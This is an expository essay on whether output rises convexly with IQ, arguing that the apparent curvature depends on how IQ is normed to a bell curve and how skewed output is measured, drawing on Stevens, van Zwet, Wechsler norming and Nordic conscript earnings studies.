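# Does output rise convexly with cognitive ability? How the answer depends on the scale of ability

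## What does it mean to say that output is convex in ability, and what is an IQ point?

Cognitive ability is the capacity to reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists estimate it with standardized tests, the best known of which yield an intelligence quotient, or IQ. Output is whatever a person produces, such as finished work, sales, patents or scientific papers, or the pay they receive for it. People who score higher tend to produce more, with many exceptions. Many writers on talent also claim that output rises convexly with ability.

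A rising curve is convex if it gets steeper as it rises. Formally, a rising function *f* is convex if the gain from a step of fixed size *h*, which is *f*(*x* + *h*) − *f*(*x*), grows as *x* grows. If output is convex in ability, the same increase in ability adds more output at the top of the range than at the bottom, and small differences among the ablest people can matter a lot. A concave curve flattens as it rises, so extra ability adds the most output for the least able, and small differences at the top can matter little.

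Both views have defenders. The psychologist Earl Hunt took the concave view in his 1995 article *The Role of Intelligence in Modern Society*, concluding that the IQ score "measures something with decreasing marginal value". He was replying to *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that IQ was dividing American society. To hold either view, we need to know which steps in ability are equal. This is worth questioning for IQ points, though not for inches or kilograms, because the way test publishers construct the points strongly affects the shape of any curve plotted against them.

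### Four people and three sets of labels

Suppose that four engineers have IQs of 100, 115, 130 and 145 and solve 1, 2, 4 and 8 standard problems a day, respectively. The first 15-point increase in IQ comes with one extra problem a day, the next with two and the last with four, so the graph of problems solved against IQ is convex.

A second tester scores the same engineers 1, 2, 4 and 8. Their order and their work are unchanged, but each unit of score now goes with exactly one more problem, so the graph is a straight line. A third tester scores them 1, 4, 16 and 64. The first step adds one problem over 3 units of score, the second adds two over 12, and the third adds four over 48. The gain per unit of score drops from a third of a problem to a sixth to a twelfth, so the graph is concave.

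| Problems solved per day | IQ | Second tester's score | Third tester's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 115 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 130 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 145 | 8 | 64 |
| Shape of the graph | convex | straight | concave |

One can fairly object that the second tester took people's output and called it their ability. But this objection supports the convex graph only if there is some reason, independent of the output figures, to think that the gap between 130 and 145 is the same amount of ability as the gap between 100 and 115.

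The trick works for any strictly rising relation. Let *x* be a person's score and *f*(*x*) the output that goes with it. Give each person a new score *u* = *f*(*x*). Because *f* always rises, the new scores keep everyone in the same order, and output plotted against *u* is a straight line. To make output follow some other rising curve *g*, give each person the score at which *g* reaches that person's output. The third tester did this with the square-root curve, which is why those scores are the squares of the outputs. In real data, people with equal scores differ in output, so the argument applies to the average output at each score. The relation must be strictly rising because no order-preserving relabelling can remove a plateau or a dip in output.

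Relabelling each score *x* as *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, changes only the zero and the unit. Equal gaps stay equal, so a convex curve stays convex. No other relabelling preserves the shape of every curve. If output is a straight line in the old score, stretching some gaps in the score relative to others bends the line, because equal steps in the new score no longer match equal steps in output. A particular curve may stay convex under a particular stretching. For example, squeezing the gaps at the top of the scale makes a convex curve more convex.

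### What kind of scale is IQ?

The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. He was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured and could not agree on what "measurement" meant. Stevens argued that assigning numbers by a consistent rule is measurement of some kind, and that the useful question is which kind.

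He called numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts, a nominal scale. An ordinal scale conveys only order. His example is the hardness of minerals, where any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. An interval scale also needs an operation for establishing that two differences are equal. Thermometer makers, for example, mark off equal intervals of temperature by equal volumes of expansion. The zero is still a convention, so Centigrade converts to Fahrenheit by a formula of the form *ax* + *b*. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, and only the unit is arbitrary. One plank can therefore be twice as long as another, but it makes no sense to call one day twice as warm as another on the Centigrade scale.

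Together with the relabelling result, this means that "output is convex in ability" is definitely true or false only if ability is measured on an interval scale or a stronger one. On an ordinal scale, the four engineers' graphs are equally valid.

Stevens listed intelligence scales among his examples of ordinal scales, but later on the same page he wrote that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". How closely they do so is still in dispute. Herrnstein and Murray described the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread (15 points on most IQ tests), as "like an inch". Hunt rejected the comparison because an inch adds the same length to a five-foot board as to a six-foot one, whereas a standard deviation depends on how much people in a particular population differ.

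IQ's long record of useful prediction seems to justify treating it as an interval scale for many purposes, but it is weak support for drawing conclusions from the curvature of a relationship. Stevens thought that, strictly, psychologists should not compute means and standard deviations from ordinal scores, but that the practice had "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it so often gave fruitful results. Suppose someone replaced every IQ in a normal population with its percentile, which strongly compresses both ends of the scale. The new scores would still correlate with the old ones at about 0.98, so most findings about how closely test scores correlate with school grades or job performance would hardly change. Curvature is the exception because it depends on the relative size of the gaps between scores, which the conversion changes.

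Hunt's own argument runs into the same difficulty. He imagined a brain injury or infection that takes 20 points off a young man's IQ. A medical or law student who started at 140 would probably still finish his courses, with a somewhat lower class rank. A manual worker who started at 80 would face a substantial risk of homelessness and poverty. Hunt offered this as a reason to deny that IQ is a linear measure of the underlying trait. That may be right, if 20 points near the bottom amount to more ability than 20 points near the top, but it is also possible that the amounts are the same and the loss does more damage to someone who had little ability to spare. We cannot tell which is right from scores and outcomes alone, because relabelling the scores turns either account into the other.

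### Output has a scale too

Whether the curve is convex also depends on how output is measured. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra IQ point goes with 1% more pay and that average pay is $40,000 at IQ 100. Average pay is then about $46,400 at 115, $53,900 at 130 and $62,600 at 145. Each 15-point step adds more dollars than the last (about $6,400, $7,500 and $8,700), so the curve is convex in dollars. If we plot the logarithm of pay instead, the line is straight, because equal percentage gains are equal distances on a logarithmic scale.

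Pay poses less of a scale problem than ability does, because dollars form a ratio scale, the only kind on which Stevens thought logarithms proper. The two graphs of pay are therefore consistent. One shows how many dollars go with a point and the other shows what percentage, and a reader who knows which is which can convert between them. Readers go wrong when they take a straight line in logarithms to mean that points at the top are worth no more money than points at the bottom, or when they mistake the same finding, redrawn in dollars, for a discovery about the power of high intelligence.

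A less familiar case is the poverty analysis by Herrnstein and Murray that Hunt discussed. They used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a US Department of Labor study that followed more than 12,000 people from 1979, with a military entrance test as a proxy for IQ. They fitted a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of being poor as a straight line. With parents' social and economic status held fixed, the coefficient on IQ was −0.84 per standard deviation, which means that each 15 points divides the odds of poverty by about 2.3. If 5% of people at IQ 100 were poor, the same coefficient would give about 22% at IQ 70, 11% at 85, 2% at 115 and 1% at 130. Going from 70 to 85 would then cut the risk by 11 percentage points, while going from 115 to 130 would cut it by about one.

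Hunt concluded from a plot of such probabilities that the relation between poverty and IQ virtually vanishes among people of moderate ability or moderate family background. It does nearly vanish when measured in percentage points, but under the model that Herrnstein and Murray fitted, it does not weaken at all when measured in odds. A probability cannot fall below zero, so any such curve has to flatten somewhere, and the flattening alone is poor evidence that ability has stopped mattering.

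Many measures of output have no natural unit. A supervisor's rating from one to five is an ordinal scale, and so, most likely, is a panel's judgement of an essay's quality. When researchers plot one of these against IQ, they can stretch both axes at will. Even so, assumptions of linearity tend to enter the results. The psychologist John Hunter, reviewing studies of a Labor Department aptitude test in 1986, put the true correlation between intelligence and job performance at about 0.5. According to Hunt, that figure relied heavily on extending observed relations beyond the range of the data by assuming they were linear. A scientific committee that reviewed the test preferred the observed correlations, nearly all of them between 0.2 and 0.3. Hunt thought the true value lay between these estimates, and only for comparable jobs.

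### From mental age to rank

This would be only a small problem for the claim that output is convex in ability if IQ points were equal amounts of something. Whether they are depends on how testers define IQ points, which they have done in two quite different ways.

IQ was originally a quotient. Testers gave a set of problems to many children and worked out the average score at each age. A child who did as well as the average ten-year-old had a mental age of ten, and the child's IQ was mental age divided by actual age, times 100. *Standardization and the Intelligence Quotient*, by Lally, Valentine-French and Ramoo, gives the examples of a ten-year-old and an eight-year-old who both perform like an average ten-year-old. The ten-year-old has an IQ of 100, and the eight-year-old has an IQ of 10 ÷ 8 × 100, or 125.

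A point on this scale stood for a fraction of a year's normal development, but the fraction varied with age. One year of mental age is worth 20 points to a five-year-old, 12.5 to an eight-year-old and 10 to a ten-year-old, and there is no evidence that children gain the same amount of ability in a year at five as in a year at ten. The formula does not work for adults. Scores on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material generally decline from early adulthood on, so a 40-year-old who reasons as well as the average 20-year-old is doing well for his age, yet the formula would give him an IQ of 50.

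Most modern tests no longer use the division, but the score is still called an IQ. It shows a person's position among people of the same age. Psychologists call it a deviation IQ because it is based on how many standard deviations the person is from the average.

### How a publisher norms a test

Pearson's Wechsler scales are the standard example. The current editions are the WAIS-5 for adults and the WISC-V for children. Norming, the procedure that turns test answers into IQs, begins with a reference sample meant to mirror a population. For the adult test, Pearson collected the sample in 2023 and 2024 and matched it to the census on five demographic variables (*What's new with the WAIS-5?*, 2024). The sample for the children's test was 2,200 children aged 6 to 16, an average of 200 for each year of age.

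Each person in the sample takes a set of subtests, such as defining words, copying patterns with blocks or recalling strings of digits, and gets a raw score on each: so many points for so many correct answers. The publisher then ranks the raw scores within each age group. A percentile rank is the percentage of the group that scored at or below a given level. The next step swaps each percentile for a position on the normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape of statistics textbooks. Half of the area under that curve lies below its centre, about 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, and about 98% lies below two. So a child at the 84th percentile gets a position of +1, and a child at the 98th gets roughly +2. Last comes a change of zero and unit. Subtest scores on the Wechsler tests have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so +1 becomes 13. For whole IQs the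 mean is 100 and the standard deviation 15, so +1 becomes 115. In symbols, if *p* is the share of the reference group at or below a person's raw score, and *z*(*p*) is the point on the standard normal curve with that share below it, then

IQ = 100 + 15 × *z*(*p*).

Scores made this way are called "normalized". The procedure is old and widespread. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Intellectual Development of Youths*, a US government report on a national sample aged 12 to 17, describes how percentile equivalents and normalized scaled scores were derived for two subtests of an earlier Wechsler test for children. The NIH Toolbox, a battery of cognitive tests from the US National Institutes of Health, has look-up tables that convert raw scores into normalized scores with the same mean of 10 and standard deviation of 3. Publishers usually smooth such tables across neighbouring ages, because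 percentiles based on 200 children are fairly uneven.

A raw score alone therefore does not determine a child's scaled score. In the WISC-V tables in *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), 43 raw points on the block-copying subtest give a scaled score of 20 to a child who has just turned six and 18 to a child who has just turned eight.

To get from subtests to a composite such as the IQ, the examiner adds up the scaled scores and looks up the sum in another table, which the publisher has also normed. *Expanded Index Scores* (Raiford, Drozdick and colleagues, 2015) gives the table for a verbal composite of four subtests. A child who scores 13 on all four, one standard deviation above average each time, has a sum of 52, which converts to 118, not 115. The composite is higher because it measures how rare a performance is, and doing that well on four subtests at once is rarer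 than doing it on one. The same sum on the paper's reasoning composite converts to 120.

The standard error of the verbal composite, the typical gap between a child's score and the score that an error-free test would give, averages about 3.4 points, so a one-point difference between two children is well within measurement error. Composites also may not measure the same mixture of abilities at every level. Hunt cites a 1989 study by Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel, who found that scores on different Wechsler subtests correlate more strongly among people of below-average IQ than among people of above-average IQ. Two people at 85 probably share a general weakness, while two people at 130 may well have different strengths, which makes it harder to regard the 15 points from 115 to 130 as more of whatever separates 70 from 85.

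### Why the scores always form a bell

A normalized IQ score follows a bell curve because of how the publisher constructs it. The publisher ranks the people in the sample by raw score and assigns each rank a position on a normal curve. The IQs would form a bell even if the raw scores had bunched at the low end with a long tail of high ones, or had formed two humps. Squaring or cubing every raw score first would also change nothing, because the ranks would stay the same. The procedure discards any information the raw scores held about the distances between people and replaces it with the distances of the normal curve. Textbooks often present the bell curve as a finding about people. Lally and colleagues, for example, write that studies show IQ to be normally distributed in the population, as many other measures are.

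Hunt's article gives a simpler formula, in which the tester subtracts the average raw score, divides by the standard deviation of the raw scores, multiplies by 15 and adds 100. This changes only the zero and the unit, so the distribution of scores keeps its shape. The two methods agree when the raw scores are already normal and can give different IQs when they are not. If a test has an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 50 is three standard deviations above the average, so Hunt's formula gives 145. If 2% of people score 50 or more, ranking gives about 131, which is nearly a whole standard deviation lower for the same answers.

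This makes it possible to say what an IQ point is. It is a unit of rank, with the ranks spaced out in the way the normal curve dictates. The 15 points from 100 to 115 are whatever improvement in performance carries a person from ahead of 50% of the reference group to ahead of 84%. The 15 points from 130 to 145 are whatever carries someone from ahead of 97.7% to ahead of 99.9%. Nothing in the procedure checks that the two improvements are the same size. (Psychometricians have looked for equal units elsewhere, mainly in latent-trait models, which infer ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.)

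If ability is normally distributed in the population, then IQ is an interval scale and each point represents an equal improvement in ability, because matching ranks to a normal curve recovers the true amounts, up to a choice of zero and unit. But IQ scores are not evidence that ability is normally distributed, since they would form a bell curve whatever its distribution was. People sometimes defend the assumption by analogy with height, which is shaped by many small influences that add up, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. However, influences that add on one scale multiply on another, so the analogy assumes that we already know on which scale of ability they add. If ability is not normally distributed, IQ may still space people sensibly, but the spacing is a convention, and the bend in a graph of output against IQ is partly a product of that convention.

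An IQ score also depends on the reference group. In Hunt's comparison, a man six and a half feet tall is more than two standard deviations above the average for North American men but close to the average for professional basketball players. If height were scored as IQ is, he would get a different score in each group. The average also changes over time. Lally and colleagues put the rise in average performance on intelligence tests at about three points a decade, though whether people have become cleverer is debatable. If that rate held for thirty years, a person of average performance at the end would score about 109 on norms from the start. Partly for this reason, publishers renew their norms, which sets the average back to 100 each time.

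### Above the sample

Ranking can set IQ scores only in the range where the sample contains people. Among 200 children of one age, the best performer stands at roughly the 99.5th percentile, which corresponds to an IQ of about 140. Pooling all 2,200 children of the WISC-V sample helps somewhat. The normal curve predicts that about three of them will exceed 145 on any one composite and about one will exceed 150, while the chance of finding even one above 160 is around 7%. Raiford and colleagues (2019) report that only 16 children in the sample reached 150 on any composite, even though each child has many composites.

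The IQ scale extends to scores so high that, under a normal distribution, we would expect no one alive to have them. At the request of the National Association for Gifted Children, Pearson extended the WISC-V norms so that subtest scores run up to 28 instead of 19 and composite scores run up to 210. According to the report, a normal distribution puts one child in 20 million at a full-scale IQ of 180 or above. The same calculation puts about one in nine trillion at 210 or above, and nine trillion is more than a thousand times the number of people alive.

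To support the extension, the publisher added a sample of 108 highly gifted children, supplied by psychologists from the association. Their average full IQ rose from 134.9 on the ordinary norms to 136.3 on the extended ones, and about 43% of them scored higher. The highest full IQ in the group was 162, 48 points below the top of the scale. The association's experts confirmed that the scores were as they expected. This is some evidence that the extended scale puts gifted children in a sensible order, and the scale may well help a school tell one very able child from another. But the experts' confirmation has no bearing on whether the step from 150 to 165 covers as much ability as the step from 100 to 115.

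The subtest tables show how coarse the scale becomes at the top. For a child who has just turned six, raw scores of 20, 21 and 22 on the pattern-completion subtest convert to scaled scores of 18, 19 and 20. Each further raw point then adds two scaled points, the equivalent of ten IQ points, until a raw score of 26 converts to 28. Raw scores from 27 to 32 also convert to 28. Taken literally, a scaled score of 28 is six standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one child in a billion would reach under a normal distribution.

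Claims that output is convex in ability are mostly about what someone with an IQ of 145 or 160 can do that someone at 130 cannot. In this range, the number of IQ points between two people comes from the formula for the normal curve, with few or no tested people behind it. A test publisher who assumed a longer upper tail would place the same people further apart, which would make the curve of their output less convex, while a shorter tail would make it more convex.

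## Why does skewed output curve upward against a normed score?

Test publishers fit ability scores to a normal curve, but output is generally left in its original units. Pay, sales, patents and scientific papers usually have a right-skewed distribution, in which most people have modest amounts and a few have far more. A graph of any of these against IQ tends to bend upward simply because the two axes space the same people differently.

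### Matching people by rank

Suppose an IQ test ranks people in exactly the order of their output. Each person is then at the same percentile of IQ and output, so someone at the 84th percentile of IQ is also at the 84th percentile of output. To find the output that goes with an IQ, we convert the IQ to a percentile and look up the output at that percentile.

In symbols, let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which someone's IQ exceeds 100, so that an IQ of 130 is *z* = 2. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a normal population below *z*, and let *Q*(*p*) be the output of the person who has a share *p* of the population below them. Statisticians call *Q* the quantile function. Output *Y* is then

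*Y* = *Q*(Φ(*z*)).

The simplest case is lognormal output, meaning output whose logarithm follows a normal curve. Suppose the median is 1 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1. Someone *z* standard deviations above average in log output then produces *Y* = e^*z*. Because the two rankings agree, that person is also *z* standard deviations above average in IQ. Output is therefore 1 at IQ 100, 2.7 at 115, 7.4 at 130 and 20.1 at 145, so the three 15-point steps add 1.7, 4.7 and 12.7.

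This calculation doesn't depend on ability. One could rank a country's towns by population, convert the ranks to normed scores with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and plot population against the scores. The graph would curve sharply upward because town sizes are very skewed, and the curve would not be evidence that a high score has any special effect on population.

The table applies the same rule to four distributions of output, each scaled so that the median person produces 1.

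| IQ | Lognormal | Pareto | Exponential | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 115 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.68 |
| 130 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 1.95 |
| 145 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 9.5 | 2.00 |

The uniform column describes output spread evenly between 0 and 2, with no skew. Its curve is concave above the median because normal scores keep rising with rarity even as output nears its maximum of 2.

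The Pareto distribution is a common model of very high incomes. In the version shown here, doubling any high output threshold leaves a quarter as many people above it. Pareto output rises faster than exponentially with IQ. Each 15-point step above 100 multiplies lognormal output by 2.7, but it multiplies Pareto output by 1.8, then 2.6, then 4.1. The Pareto factor grows because the normal curve thins out faster and faster. About 32% of people above IQ 100 are above 115, about 14% of those above 115 are above 130, and only 6% of those above 130 are above 145. The more sharply the number of people falls at each step, the more Pareto output is multiplied. At IQ 160 the Pareto formula gives 126 times the median output, against 55 for the lognormal, though no norming sample has enough people at that level to check either number.

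### The exact condition

Van Zwet's *Convex Transformations of Random Variables* (1964) gives a precise account of when the curve is convex. It orders distributions by skewness. One distribution precedes another if an increasing convex function turns a variable with the first distribution into a variable with the second. Statisticians now call this the convex transform order.

If the first distribution is the normal and the second is the distribution of output, the function that turns the first into the second is *Q*(Φ(*z*)), which is the output curve. So when test and output rank people identically, output is convex in a normed score over its whole range exactly when the normal distribution precedes the output distribution in van Zwet's order.

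This version of the condition is easier to check. In Van Zwet's spacing test, we move up the population one small slice of people at a time and divide the gap in output across each slice by the gap in *z*. The curve is convex throughout if this ratio never falls.

*Expectile based measures of skewness* (2019) sets out a version that compares any three percentiles at a time, which a researcher can use with only a few percentiles of output. The 50th, 84th and 98th percentiles are about one standard deviation apart on the normal scale, so the gap in output between the upper two must be at least as large as the gap between the lower two. If median pay is $40,000 and pay at the 84th percentile is $60,000, pay at the 98th must be at least $80,000. The same kind of inequality must hold for every other set of three percentiles.

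This is a stricter requirement than skewness in the everyday sense. The usual coefficient of skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Van Zwet proved that an increasing convex transformation never lowers it, but a high coefficient does not guarantee a convex curve. For example, if 90% of a firm's staff earn close to $40,000 and 10% earn close to $100,000, pay is strongly right-skewed. But if a normed score ranks the staff by pay, the curve of pay against that score is almost flat up to about 119, rises steeply, and is then almost flat again, so it is concave where the steep rise levels off.

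Van Zwet's order therefore leaves many pairs of distributions unranked. He accepted this in exchange for more meaningful comparisons, since a single coefficient can rank any two distributions but often gives little information about either.

### Heavy tails are neither necessary nor sufficient

A heavy tail is neither necessary nor sufficient for output to look convex against a bell curve, though people sometimes loosely say that "heavy-tailed output looks convex against a bell curve". In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve. Mathematicians usually reserve the term for distributions whose tails die away more slowly than the exponential distribution's.

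The exponential distribution, which describes, for example, the waiting time until a random event that is equally likely at every moment, does not have a heavy tail by this standard. Yet the exponential column of the table gains 1.7, then 2.8, then 4.1, so its curve is convex. Van Zwet proved that the curve is also convex for the whole gamma family, none of which has a heavy tail. This family includes the total time taken by several such waits in a row. As the number of waits grows, the total comes closer to a normal distribution and the curve comes closer to a straight line, but it stays convex.

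Some quantities have heavy tails on both sides, such as the yearly profit of financial traders, who can lose as much as they can gain. A standard model is Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a symmetrical bell with long tails. If a test ranked the traders perfectly, those at IQs of 55, 70, 85, 100, 115, 130 and 145 would have profits of −9.2, −3.3, −1.2, 0, 1.2, 3.3 and 9.2. Profit rises by 5.9, 2.1, 1.2, 1.2, 2.1 and 5.9 over the successive 15-point steps, so the curve is concave below the median and convex above it.

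In general, if the output distribution is symmetrical about the median, any upward bend in the curve above the median comes with a downward bend below it. Van Zwet concluded that two symmetrical distributions are comparable in his order only if they differ in nothing but zero and unit. Someone who cares only about the top half of the range could still call the traders' curve convex there, but the claim that each step in ability adds more than the last would be false for the less able half of traders.

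### When the test predicts output imperfectly

No real test ranks people in the order of their output. Let *r* be the correlation between IQ and log output, and suppose that the two are jointly normal. This means that among people with the same *z*, log output follows a normal curve centred on *rz*, with a variance of 1 − *r*². (The median of output is still 1 and the standard deviation of its logarithm is still 1.) A lognormal variable whose logarithm has mean *m* and variance *v* has an average of e^(*m* + *v*/2), because the long right tail pulls the average above the median. Average output at a given *z* is therefore

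E[*Y* | *z*] = exp(*rz* + (1 − *r*²)/2).

| IQ | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.0 |
| 115 | 1.65 | 2.13 | 2.40 | 2.7 |
| 130 | 1.65 | 2.87 | 3.96 | 7.4 |
| 145 | 1.65 | 3.88 | 6.52 | 20.1 |

Each 15-point increase in score multiplies average output by e^*r*, which is 1.35 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.65 at 0.5. These two correlations roughly match the rival estimates of the link between test scores and job performance that Hunt reported. At *r* = 0.3, the step from 130 to 145 adds 1.8 times as much output as the step from 100 to 115. It adds 2.7 times as much at *r* = 0.5 and 7.4 times as much at a perfect correlation.

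When *r* is zero the curve is flat, even though output is as skewed as before. Norming and skew therefore shape the curve only if ability and output are associated. The strength of that association has to be measured. If a researcher finds *r* = 0.3, 15 more points go with about 35% more output, and the skew makes this constant percentage a larger absolute increase at each step up the scale.

The curve's steepness also depends on how unequal output is. If the standard deviation of log output is *σ*, the multiplier for 15 points is e^(*rσ*). A correlation of 0.5 in a job where *σ* is 0.6 gives the same multiplier, 1.35, as a correlation of 0.3 in a job where *σ* is 1. The curve alone therefore can't distinguish a strong correlation in a fairly equal occupation from a weak one in a very unequal occupation.

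The result holds for any output distribution that meets van Zwet's condition, not only the lognormal, if output is linked to IQ through a hidden normal variable *w* = *rz* + noise. A person's output is then *Q*(Φ(*w*)), which is a convex function of *z* for each fixed value of the noise. Average output is an average of these convex curves, so it is also convex. A weak link makes the bend gentler but does not reverse it.

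Earnings data provide some direct evidence that skew contributes to the upward curve. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary draft, compared the test scores of Finnish military conscripts with their earnings at ages 35 to 45. When he plotted men's average position in the earnings ranking against their position in the test ranking, the relation was almost a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile, with slight steepening at the top. The steepening at the top was more visible when he plotted earnings in euros instead. Terviö called this natural, because a variable's skewness does not affect its ranks.

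### How the curve can still flatten at the top

The formula above assumes that the link between IQ and output is equally strong at every level. Norming cannot guarantee this, because it fixes the distribution of the scores but not how output varies with them.

Let *m*(*z*) be average log output at *z*, and suppose that the spread around it is constant. Average output is then proportional to e^*m*(*z*), and differentiating twice shows that the curve is convex only where

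*m*″ + (*m*′)² ≥ 0.

Output stays convex in IQ as long as the slope of log output falls by no more per standard deviation than the square of the slope. With a slope of 0.3 the limit is only 0.09, so a modest weakening of the link can make the curve concave. If output is multiplied by 1.35 from IQ 100 to 115, by 1.35 from 115 to 130 and by 1.2 from 130 to 145, the three steps add 0.55, 0.74 and 0.57, and the curve is concave at the top. With a perfect correlation the slope is 1, and the link would have to weaken much faster to have the same effect.

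If log output varies more among very able people than among moderately able people, average output rises faster with ability than the typical person's output does. A variance of log output 0.2 higher at a score of 145 than at 130 would by itself raise average output at 145 by about 10%.

The best-known evidence of weakening at the top comes from Sweden, where Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 men who had taken a compulsory conscription test. The researchers expected family background and cumulative advantage to matter more than ability for reaching the highest positions. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

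Keuschnigg and colleagues put wages on the horizontal axis and average ability on the vertical one, which changes how skew affects the graph. If ability and the logarithm of wages are jointly normal, average ability rises in a straight line with log wages. It is therefore concave in wages measured in euros, even if the link is equally strong at all levels. With a constant link, men in the top 1% of earners should on average be about twice as far above the mean in ability as men at the 90th percentile of earnings, because their log wages are 2.67 and 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Changing the wage scale cannot create a plateau, so the one they found reflects a real weakening of the link among top earners.

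Average pay can keep rising with IQ among the most able even if the typical top earner is no cleverer than the typical person one pay level below. Average pay at IQ 145 depends on how many people with that score reach each level of pay, and a few very large salaries can raise it.

### What a test ceiling does to the last stretch

A test has a ceiling when people of different ability all get the highest score. Suppose a test gives everyone above IQ 130 a score of 130. If *r* is 0.5, the average output of people at exactly 130 is 3.96, but the average for everyone at or above 130 is 4.84, because the group includes people who would have scored 140 or 150. Average output then rises by 2.44 between 115 and 130 instead of 1.56, so part of the steepening comes from the test scoring some people too low.

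The effect depends on the score the publisher uses to label everyone above 130. Their average is 2.37 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of about 136. If the publisher labels the group 136, the point lies almost exactly on the true curve. If the publisher labels it 160, the point falls far below the true curve, which is at 10.8 there, and the last stretch of the plotted curve flattens. The top subtest score in the extended Wechsler norms, six standard deviations above the mean, is a label of this kind.

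Coarse scales have a similar problem. The Finnish and Swedish militaries summarize test results in stanines, nine groups whose borders lie half a standard deviation apart. The top group has no upper border. If scores are normal, the average man in group 7 is 0.98 standard deviations above the mean, in group 8 he is 1.47 above it, and in group 9 he is 2.15 above it. The step from 8 to 9 covers 40% more of the normal scale than the step from 7 to 8, so even a relation that is straight on the normal scale would steepen at the end when plotted against the group numbers. The distortion can also change over time. According to Terviö, the Finnish military kept its borders fixed while scores rose, so more men landed in the top groups and the average stanine reached 5.87. A rescaling then lowered it to 5.17 between one test year and the next.

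A ceiling on recorded earnings has the opposite effect, flattening the curve where ability is highest. Statistics Finland replaced wages in the top 1% with the median of that group, which affected 11% of the yearly wage records of men in the top percentile of cognitive scores. A ceiling on the ability scale could also explain a plateau in average ability among top earners, because a nine-point scale gives everyone in its highest group the same score. But when Terviö replaced stanines with a nearly continuous score built from the subtests, the shape of the Finnish curve hardly changed, so a ceiling is unlikely to explain the Swedish plateau.

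### The benchmark for an upward curve

Skew and a steady association are enough to bend the graph upward, so a researcher should compare the observed curve with the curve those two alone would produce, rather than with a straight line.

The researcher can build the benchmark from the same data. She ranks people by output and converts each rank to a position *w* on the normal curve, just as a publisher does with raw test scores. She then computes the correlation *r* between *w* and the IQ position *z*. For each IQ, she draws many values of *w* from a normal distribution with mean *rz* and variance 1 − *r*², converts each one back into output with the quantile function, and takes the average. The resulting curve shows how average output would rise with IQ if output had its actual skew and the link between *w* and *z* were equally strong at every level. For lognormal output, the curve is given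 by the earlier formula.

If the observed curve matches the benchmark within sampling error, the correlation and the skew in output are enough to explain it, and the phrase "convex returns to ability" adds nothing. If the curve rises above the benchmark at the top and the researcher has ruled out a test ceiling, output grows faster with ability there than skew and a steady link can explain. A quicker check is to plot average *w* against *z*. Under the benchmark this plot is a straight line with slope *r*, so any bend is a departure from the benchmark.

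*A new class of tests for convex-ordered families* (Lando and Benjrada, 2025) develops a related method, a statistical test of whether a distribution is more or less skewed than a chosen reference in the convex transform order. The null hypothesis is that the two have the same shape. With the normal curve as the reference, a researcher could apply the test to a list of salaries and predict an upward curve without any IQ scores. The test works even when the tail is so heavy that the distribution has no finite average, and the paper applies it to river flows. If output is more skewed than the normal distribution in this sense, at least half of the people must produce less than the average. With lognormal output of the kind used above, 69% do.

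The benchmark assumes that "equally strong at every level" means a constant correlation between two normal scales. A different definition could give a somewhat different curve, so small departures from the benchmark are open to argument. A plateau like the Swedish one would be a departure on any reasonable definition.

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found that average ability rises most steeply across the highest earnings ranks. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprinted their abstract and linked it to the claim that top performers in almost any field are extremely smart. According to the abstract, men in the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners. Under the benchmark, a constant correlation of 0.4 predicts a gap of 1.07 standard deviations.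 It also predicts the steepest slope at the top, because the top few ranks cover a long stretch of the normal scale.

In Terviö's earlier Finnish figures, men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average test percentile of 60, men at the 90th had 68, and men in the top 1% had 80. With a correlation of 0.4, the benchmark gives 60, 65 and 78, so a steady link would produce most of the steepening. According to the abstract, the lowest scores are almost absent among top earners, but under the same benchmark only about 1% of men in the top earnings percentile would score more than one standard deviation below average, compared with 16% of all men.

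The Finnish data depart from the benchmark at the bottom of the earnings distribution and in the spread of ability. Because the benchmark is symmetrical, the bottom 1% of earners should score about 1.07 standard deviations below median earners, but the actual gap was about 0.5. Terviö's best guess was that some men with ordinary earning power appear near the bottom of the records because they were living abroad or unable to work, which would raise the average score there. The middle half of men in the lower part of the earnings distribution covered about 1.5 standard deviations of ability, and this narrowed to 0.9 among top earners. A constant correlation of 0.4 implies about 1.24 at every level. Top earners are therefore more alike in ability than a constant correlation implies, though a test that compresses high scores could account for part of the narrowing.

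## If ability is normally distributed, why are output and pay so skewed?

Economists started with data on incomes, which are skewed. They believed that ability is normally distributed, so they wanted to know how it could produce skewed incomes.

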